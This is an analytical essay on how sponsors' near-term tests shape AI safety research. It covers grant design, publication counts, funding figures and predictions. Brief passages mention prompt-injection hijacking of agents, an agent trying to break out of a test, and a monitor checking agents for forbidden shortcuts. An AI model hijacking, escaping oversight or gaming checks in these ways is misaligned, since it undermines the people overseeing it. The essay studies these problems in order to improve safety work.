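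In one study, shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in how closely new proposals match past work, took about four times as much funding. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the extra cost as $1 million a year.

The shift in research topic is small. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and moving on to a monkey vaccine against a relative of HIV. Similarity to past work mattered much more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

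The price may be overstated for two reasons. NIH staff told Myers that they often used these invitations to fill gaps, so scientists may already have found the topics unattractive. The invitations were also short-lived, and a sponsor that promised to fund a subject for twenty years might persuade more people to retrain. Even at this price, Myers thinks targeted grants may be worth it, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

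### Long grants that tolerate failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects to the NIH. Its reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He accepted the grant and spent nearly all his effort on the third. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for that work.

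Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story and then ask whether gentler terms would encourage more such gambles. They compared two ways of funding the same sort of scientist:

| | Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| What it funds | A person, who can change projects | A project with set deliverables |
| Length | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Typically three to five years |
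| First review | Fairly lenient about early failure | Unforgiving of failure |
| If funding ends | Two more years of reduced support | No such guarantee |

"Incentives and Creativity" follows 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compares them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still depended on ordinary grants. The comparison gives more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes scientists in traits such as field, earlier funding and number of highly cited papers.

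The Hughes programme seemed to increase the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Hughes scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work. The subject keywords on their papers were newer and changed more after the appointment. One would expect all this if they were taking bigger risks. NIH panels also gave the Hughes scientists' applications worse scores than the prize winners' applications, though some reviewers may have felt that the Hughes scientists already had enough money.

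The study did not assign scientists to funders at random. The Hughes institute chooses people it expects to do brilliantly, and it may notice promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. It also gives them generous budgets, prestige and contact with one another. The flops suggest that selection isn't the whole explanation, because picking better scientists would not obviously produce more bad papers, but extra money might produce more papers of every kind. The study is therefore better evidence for the effect of the whole package than for the effect of any one part, such as the longer deadline.

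This is consistent with Myers because the Hughes scientists, who changed direction quite readily, chose the new direction themselves. Myers measured how much a sponsor has to pay to get scientists to work on a topic the sponsor has chosen. A sponsor may get novelty fairly cheaply by relaxing its terms, but to get work on a particular topic it may have to pay a lot or look for people who already work on it.

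### How much biomedicine resembles AI

Safety grant-makers are in much the same position as the NIH. They choose between proposals from people who could apply elsewhere, they struggle to judge early work, and they may wait years to find out whether it mattered. The NIH findings probably apply to them fairly well, at least in the direction of the effects.

They carry over less well to companies, partly because changing topic is cheaper in AI. Myers points out that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and it may be useless for the next project. A researcher who trains language models can use the same chips and much of the same code to make a model safer or more capable, as some of OpenAI's human-feedback researchers did when they moved into product work.

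A company can also reassign its employees, whereas the NIH can only invite applications. Sam Altman has played down this power, saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on" (quoted in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, 2025). He may be right, but they need chips, and OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't get enough of them. A biologist can sometimes pursue an unpopular idea on a grant meant for something else, as Capecchi did. That is much harder when the experiment needs thousands of chips and the company tracks who uses them.

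The cost of chips also weakens the case for leaving early research to universities. If an experiment needs $1 million of computing, the university in the first row of the earlier table loses $940,000 and the company loses $1 million. The university is still the better choice, but now neither would do the work without a subsidy.

The $1 million a year in Myers's draft is a poor estimate of what it costs to redirect an AI researcher. The true cost is probably lower inside a company.

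### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) offers the best available comparison for AI. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

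Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The two groups differed more in which topics they studied. The companies' most influential work was on alignment and on testing models, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that appear once people are using AI. They found such words in only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers, and concluded that companies severely neglect these risks. The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so it is fairer to compare rates:

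| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
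| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The companies published much less on misinformation and medicine, but about twice as much on accuracy, which customers have an obvious reason to pay for. The last four rows show little difference. This pattern fits a near-term product test reasonably well, though not perfectly, since hospitals and banks are customers too. Several rows also include fewer than ten company papers, and most of the papers on medicine and finance were not about safety.

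The amount of alignment research is weak evidence against a product test, because Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include training on human feedback, which improves chatbots. They attribute the amount partly to a belief among researchers that AI could threaten human existence, but a company could publish a great deal of alignment research by their count without doing any on superhuman systems. The safetywashing study found a similar overlap in benchmarks.

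Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on improving models by adjusting their output, mostly in the teams that prepare models for release, while 10 to 50 work on removing dangerous knowledge from models. Safety teams made up less than 5 percent of the staff at each of the five large companies it compared. These estimates are rough, because Arb spent only about two hours on each entry in its review.

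An earlier count by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) covered only technical research on making models safe before release. Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm that count, but they took some of their OpenAI and Anthropic papers from its dataset, so the two counts are not fully independent.

### What the counts leave out

Companies don't publish all their research. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding research back from competitors. A company could be studying every day how its chatbot affects lonely users and have good legal reasons to keep the results private. The count also excludes system cards, the long documents companies publish with new models, although Arb Research says OpenAI's now contain much of its public safety work.

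Counting papers doesn't measure their quality either. Strauss and colleagues use citations as a rough guide to influence, but their data omit the main InstructGPT paper. Its citations, about 13,000, would add nearly three-quarters to the 17,709 they count for all of OpenAI's generative AI research. Citations also favour methods that many people can use, and a paper that helped one company avoid a disaster might have hardly any.

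It is hard to tell from these counts whether sponsors led any researchers to change topic. Suppose a company hires ten university researchers who already work on alignment. Its alignment papers go up and the universities' go down, but nobody has changed topic. If the company instead moves ten of its own bias researchers to alignment, its alignment papers go up by the same amount, but ten people have stopped studying bias. Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between universities and companies, so hiring could easily account for much of the difference they found.

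Separating the two would require following individual researchers and comparing their topics before and after they changed employer or sponsor, as Azoulay and colleagues did with keywords. Hiring can also redirect research. If companies pay well for alignment work and poorly for the study of bias, students will notice before they choose a subject, and the field may change substantially even if no established researcher changes topic.

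## What the episodes predict for safety research

The history of AI's sponsors suggests a pessimistic argument about safety research:

1. Sponsors judge safety research by near-term tests.
2. Research that fails its sponsor's test shrinks.
3. Some of the most valuable safety research fails near-term tests, because preventing a disaster leaves nothing to show.
4. No other sponsor makes up the loss.

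If all four premises are true, some of the most valuable safety research will shrink and stay small. Each premise is partly true but faces a serious objection.

### What customers and regulators will pay for

A near-term test can be good for safety, because customers don't want dangerous products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, describes worries about reliability and security as "leading bottlenecks to adoption" of AI agents. If a bank won't use an agent because a stranger could hijack it with instructions hidden in an email, the company selling the agent has a good reason to pay for a defence.

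Regulators can create demand too. Where the law requires a company to assess a model's risks before release, research on assessing those risks helps determine whether a model that cost billions can go on sale.

The contributors sorted their priorities into seven areas. Some of them work for frontier companies and governments, so the list may differ from what researchers would choose if funding weren't a constraint, but it's a reasonable guide. The right-hand column below, which isn't part of the original list, is a rough judgement about who would fund each area.

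| Area | One of the priorities | Who has a near-term reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents in the economy | Stopping hidden instructions from hijacking agents | Companies, because customers want it |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and patching weaknesses faster | Governments and companies |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Measuring how much a model helps an attacker | Governments |
| Child safety | Removing abuse material from training data | Companies, if regulators insist |
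| Mental health | Trials of a model's effects before wide release | Companies that fear lawsuits |
| Models anyone can download | Removing dangerous knowledge so that it is hard to put back | Hardly anyone |
| Loss of control | Checking the AI systems that supervise other AI systems | Companies that can't otherwise release a model |

In six of the seven areas, somebody has a near-term reason to pay for at least part of the work, which weakens the pessimistic argument considerably. The worst gap is in work on models that anyone can download and alter. A developer that gives its model away earns little from a safeguard that survives retraining, and most of the harm from a missing safeguard falls on other people.

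The contributors also want competitors to share safety research that gives no company much advantage, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. This is sensible, but a company that gains little advantage from such research has a reason to let its competitors pay for it.

Sometimes safety depends more on using existing methods than on new research. Such methods could have prevented many recent incidents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and developers need stronger incentives to use them. In child safety, for example, the science is fairly mature and the main problem is getting companies to adopt it.

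### Whether the research was failing anyway

Some of the research that sponsors cut was also failing by the researchers' own standards. Machine translation in the 1960s fell far short of the quality most researchers wanted, and several technologies in DARPA's Strategic Computing programme missed their targets. But DARPA stopped paying for speech recognition after one system met the written targets, and OpenAI closed its Superalignment team when nobody there had said the research had failed. The record therefore supports the weaker premise that research will probably shrink if it fails its sponsor's test, although a more sympathetic sponsor would have cut some of it too.

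It is harder to tell whether safety research is failing than whether work on capabilities is. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute explain why in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Researchers trying to make a model more capable can train it, score it, change the training and repeat. Safety researchers want to know whether the model will do serious harm once people are using it, and they can't find out by letting it try. They therefore rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply about the harm the model would do in use.

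Scientists in other fields make bad judgements too, but later experiments often correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and nobody was hurt when they turned out to be wrong. If safety researchers wrongly conclude that a model is safe, they could discover the mistake only when the model causes a catastrophe.

Neither the sponsor nor the researchers can easily tell a failing safety programme from a successful one. If a sponsor who wants to cut the programme says it was going nowhere, and researchers who want to continue say it needs more time, there may be no evidence that would show who is right.

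### The disaster that doesn't happen

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an AI disaster that would cost $100 billion, and a research programme halves that chance. On average the programme saves $500 million a year. But the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is about 90 percent without the programme and 95 percent with it. A sponsor who at first thought the programme was equally likely to work or to do nothing would put the chance that it works at only 51 percent after ten years without a disaster.

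Near misses provide better evidence. If a safety method catches an AI agent trying to break out of a test, the researchers can show their sponsor that result. But they can do this only for dangers that existing models already pose, so researchers studying systems more capable than today's still have little to show.

Useless research also lacks visible results, so a sponsor can't conclude from their absence that a project is preventing disasters. Many projects without results probably deserve to end. Some of the most valuable research likely fails near-term tests, but knowing this doesn't help a sponsor identify which research that is.

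### Whether grant-makers can fill the gap

Grant-makers have no product to sell, and their budgets are growing quickly. The figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $570 million in grants for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72 to 54 percent, so the field is becoming less dependent on one sponsor. These totals are rough, because some money is counted twice and Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general.

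This is plenty of money for salaries but much less adequate for computing, given that Anthropic alone spent $17.5 billion on its operations in one quarter of 2026. A grant also can't give a researcher access to a frontier company's unreleased models, so if a company closes a team that was studying them, a grant-maker could hire every member and still not be able to continue the work.

Even Coefficient Giving, the largest grant-maker, argues in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that total funding is still too low and that Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient's money, is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. It estimates that new donors could typically get two to five times as much value per dollar as Good Ventures gets from its last dollars in the field. Coefficient wanted to attract donors, so it had a reason to overstate the opportunities, but less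 reason to invent limits on what its main donor could fund.

Other sponsors therefore make up the loss for much theoretical work and for experiments on small or public models, but mostly not for experiments that need a frontier company's chips and unreleased models.

### How long a recovery would take

The fields that lost their funding eventually got some of it back. It took eight years for American speech recognition, about ten for British AI and about twenty for American machine translation.

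Delays in most of this research mainly meant that people got a useful technology later. Someone who had to type letters in 1990 because there was no good dictation program yet could buy one in 1997.

How much a funding gap would harm safety research depends on when AI systems much smarter than people arrive. OpenAI said in 2023 that they could arrive within the decade. If so, a field that lost its funding in 2026 and took ten or twenty years to recover would be too late to help with the first such systems. If they are fifty years away, a ten-year gap would be unfortunate but probably not disastrous.

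Recovery might also be faster now. By November 2026, only two and a half years after OpenAI closed Superalignment, frontier companies had a new commercial reason to study how to control very capable models. AI agents could help a revived field catch up. But a sponsor can restore a budget much faster than it can rebuild a team, and many of the people who worked on long-term risks at OpenAI had left by then.

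### The cases people remember

Cancellations make better stories than agreements, so a list of famous quarrels between sponsors and researchers leaves out most of DARPA's successful early work in computing. Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, calls that early success "spectacular" and gives as examples the Internet, computer graphics and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once.

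Such a list can be very misleading. Suppose, for example, that sponsors fund 100 programmes, and ten end because the sponsor and the researchers disagree about what counts as success. Historians write about eight of those ten and nine of the other 90. Someone who reads all 17 histories would think that such disagreements end nearly half of programmes, when the true figure is a tenth.

The best check is a review that covers every project. When the American armed services reviewed their research for military relevance in 1970, they disqualified less than 7 percent of the projects, although others may have passed only because they were relabelled.

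People can also remember a period as worse than it was. Haigh found that the term "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, the years of the supposed first AI winter. He thinks online summaries have done more than scholarly histories to spread the idea of that winter.

Some redirection leaves no record, because no project is cancelled when a student chooses to study chatbots because nobody funds research on superhuman systems. Famous cases therefore probably make cancellation look too common, and they are little help in estimating how many people changed subject before they applied for money. This is a reason to expect fewer dramatic closures of safety research, and more gradual drift, than the history suggests.

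### Cheap research on whatever has a score

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves, for much less money than people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small public models, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. They handled each kind separately:

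1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on the problem.
2. Five other agents, working in parallel, each proposed a way to train the model. A method could use one chip for about 30 minutes.
3. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. It rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
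5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The program combined these shares by multiplying them together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of benchmarks. A method that achieved 60 percent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 percent, but its combined score would be zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark to score well, though they could still neglect whatever the benchmarks didn't measure.

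For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea and together covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The contest was not quite fair, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts. But a sponsor may care more about the price. The researchers cost $150 an hour, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training.

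Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 percent on an automated safety audit. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent.

Agents need a score to improve, so they can't yet make the same progress on a danger that nobody has learned to measure. They also seem to be poor judges of which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Another researcher would agree on an estimated 77 percent. Almost all the models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

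Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model's judgments could match the researchers' and still be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that the models had used too little computing to assess the proposals carefully. People and models might both do better with more time.

Cheap agents will almost certainly shift the output of safety research towards problems where progress can be scored. Human effort may shift that way too, depending on the sponsor. Suppose a team has five people improving benchmark scores and five looking for dangers that nobody can measure yet, and agents take over the first group's work. Moving that group to the unmeasured dangers would double the number of people working on them, but a manager who sees scores rising every week may instead question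 whether the team needs the second group.

Chen and colleagues favour having people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods. This could work well, because each new benchmark lets agents work on a danger that nobody could measure before. They also suggest a tool that would create a test from a few examples of a new kind of bad behaviour. But they expect some serious failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. Studying those would take many long and expensive runs, so safety could improve more slowly than capability.

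People who supervise AI models that do research will face the same problem as sponsors. Bowkis and colleagues compare them to a funding body that has to evaluate the results of a grant. Because AI models learn partly from human approval, the mistakes left in their research will tend to be the ones that human reviewers are worst at noticing. Safety researchers who now say their managers can't judge their work may soon have to judge a thousand reports from AI agents.

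### Four predictions

The record supports some modest predictions about research whose sponsors want early results. Each prediction below could prove wrong by the end of 2028.

| Subject | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | In 2028, frontier companies will publish at least twice as many papers on making agents reliable and hard to hijack as on supervising AI more capable than its overseers. | A ratio below two to one |
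| Names | Most new safety teams that frontier companies announce in 2027 and 2028 will have names about present concerns, such as security, reliability or resilience. | Half or more with names about alignment, AGI or superintelligence |
| Computing shares | No frontier company will publish an outside audit of how much computing it gives to long-term safety research. | One such audit |
| Publication | In 2027 and 2028, the American government's testing centre will publish more full assessments of Chinese models than of American ones. | At least as many assessments of American models |

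The prediction about topics could easily fail. If companies can't release their strongest models without learning to control them, they may publish a lot of research on supervising very capable AI. That would be good news, and it would be evidence that companies can have commercial reasons to fund work that once looked purely long-term. For a fair count, somebody should define the two topics before 2028 and have people who don't know the prediction sort the papers.

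The prediction about names is the least informative, because a company can rename a team without changing its work. There is already some evidence against it. When Arb Research reviewed OpenAI's safety teams in 2025, it found no named successor to Superalignment, but one team was called Alignment and another, for "Misalignment Research", was forthcoming. We would learn more by comparing a team's papers from before and after it was renamed.

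The prediction about computing power tests whether companies will let outsiders check them. It doesn't measure how much they give to long-term safety, since a company could devote a third of its chips to that work and keep the figure private. The prediction about publication is the most likely to hold, because all five of the centre's full reports since the start of 2025 have been about Chinese models, but a single decision by the White House could still make it wrong.

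Even if all four predictions come true, sponsors' tests may not be the reason. Companies might publish more about hijacked agents because hijackings have become common. A failed prediction would be more useful, because it would show where the pessimistic argument goes wrong.

### Agreeing on a test beforehand

The speech researchers of the 1980s kept their sponsor partly because both sides had agreed on how to score the work. Safety researchers can reach similar agreements with their funders for problems they know how to measure, and two features of Chen and colleagues' experiment are worth copying. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results and could not change the description afterwards. One benchmark also stayed hidden from the agents, so they couldn't aim for it.

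When work has no score, the sponsor and the researchers can still agree on who will judge it and how. Baig and colleagues had researchers rate proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then rate the proposals again. Agreement with other researchers was 53 percent before discussion and, among ratings that people felt strongly about, 68 percent afterwards. Any grant-maker could try this at little expense. It makes ratings more consistent but not necessarily more correct, because reviewers can talk each other into a mistake.

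### Promises of computing that outsiders can check

A promise of computing power is worth more if outsiders can check that it is being kept. They could not check OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team. Companies may worry that an audit would reveal their secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends research on hardware mechanisms that would let a company prove it was keeping a promise without revealing anything else.

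How safety research is defined matters more now that agents can do some of it. A company could use up its whole safety allowance by running thousands of agents to raise scores on public benchmarks. That work might be useful, but it would leave nothing for the research the promise was meant to protect.

### Long grants to people

Biomedical scientists with long, forgiving grants seem to take more risks, but AI safety grants are often much shorter. In one call for better ways to test AI's capabilities, Open Philanthropy offered $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. Someone with a six-month grant has to start looking for the next one almost immediately, and will probably choose a project that can produce results in time to apply for it.

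Because AI changes every few months, a five-year grant that lets researchers change projects should suit it better than a contract with fixed deliverables. The main weakness of such grants in AI is that they cover salaries but not computing. A researcher with five secure years and no computing budget will tend to do theory, whether or not theory is the best use of those years.

### Several sponsors

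A research group with several sponsors can survive the loss of one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the nonprofit safety laboratory obtained commitments from five main supporters in 2025. FAR.AI expected this to help it offer long-term jobs, stay independent and "weather funding environment changes". It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

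Having several sponsors protects a research group less if they would all leave for the same reasons. Suppose a group has five sponsors, each with a 20 percent chance of dropping it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all five in one year is about 1 in 3,000. If all five have their wealth in AI companies, one crash could make them leave together, and the chance of losing them all could be close to 20 percent.

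Some safety funders that look separate share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Jaan Tallinn supplied the rest. Both were among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform.

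Other sponsors are less likely to lose their funding at the same time. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and takes none from major AI companies or their employees. It expected to raise its total for 2026 to around $100 million. A safety group funded by a sponsor like that, a government agency and a donor with AI wealth would have to write three kinds of application, but a fall in AI shares would be unlikely to close it.
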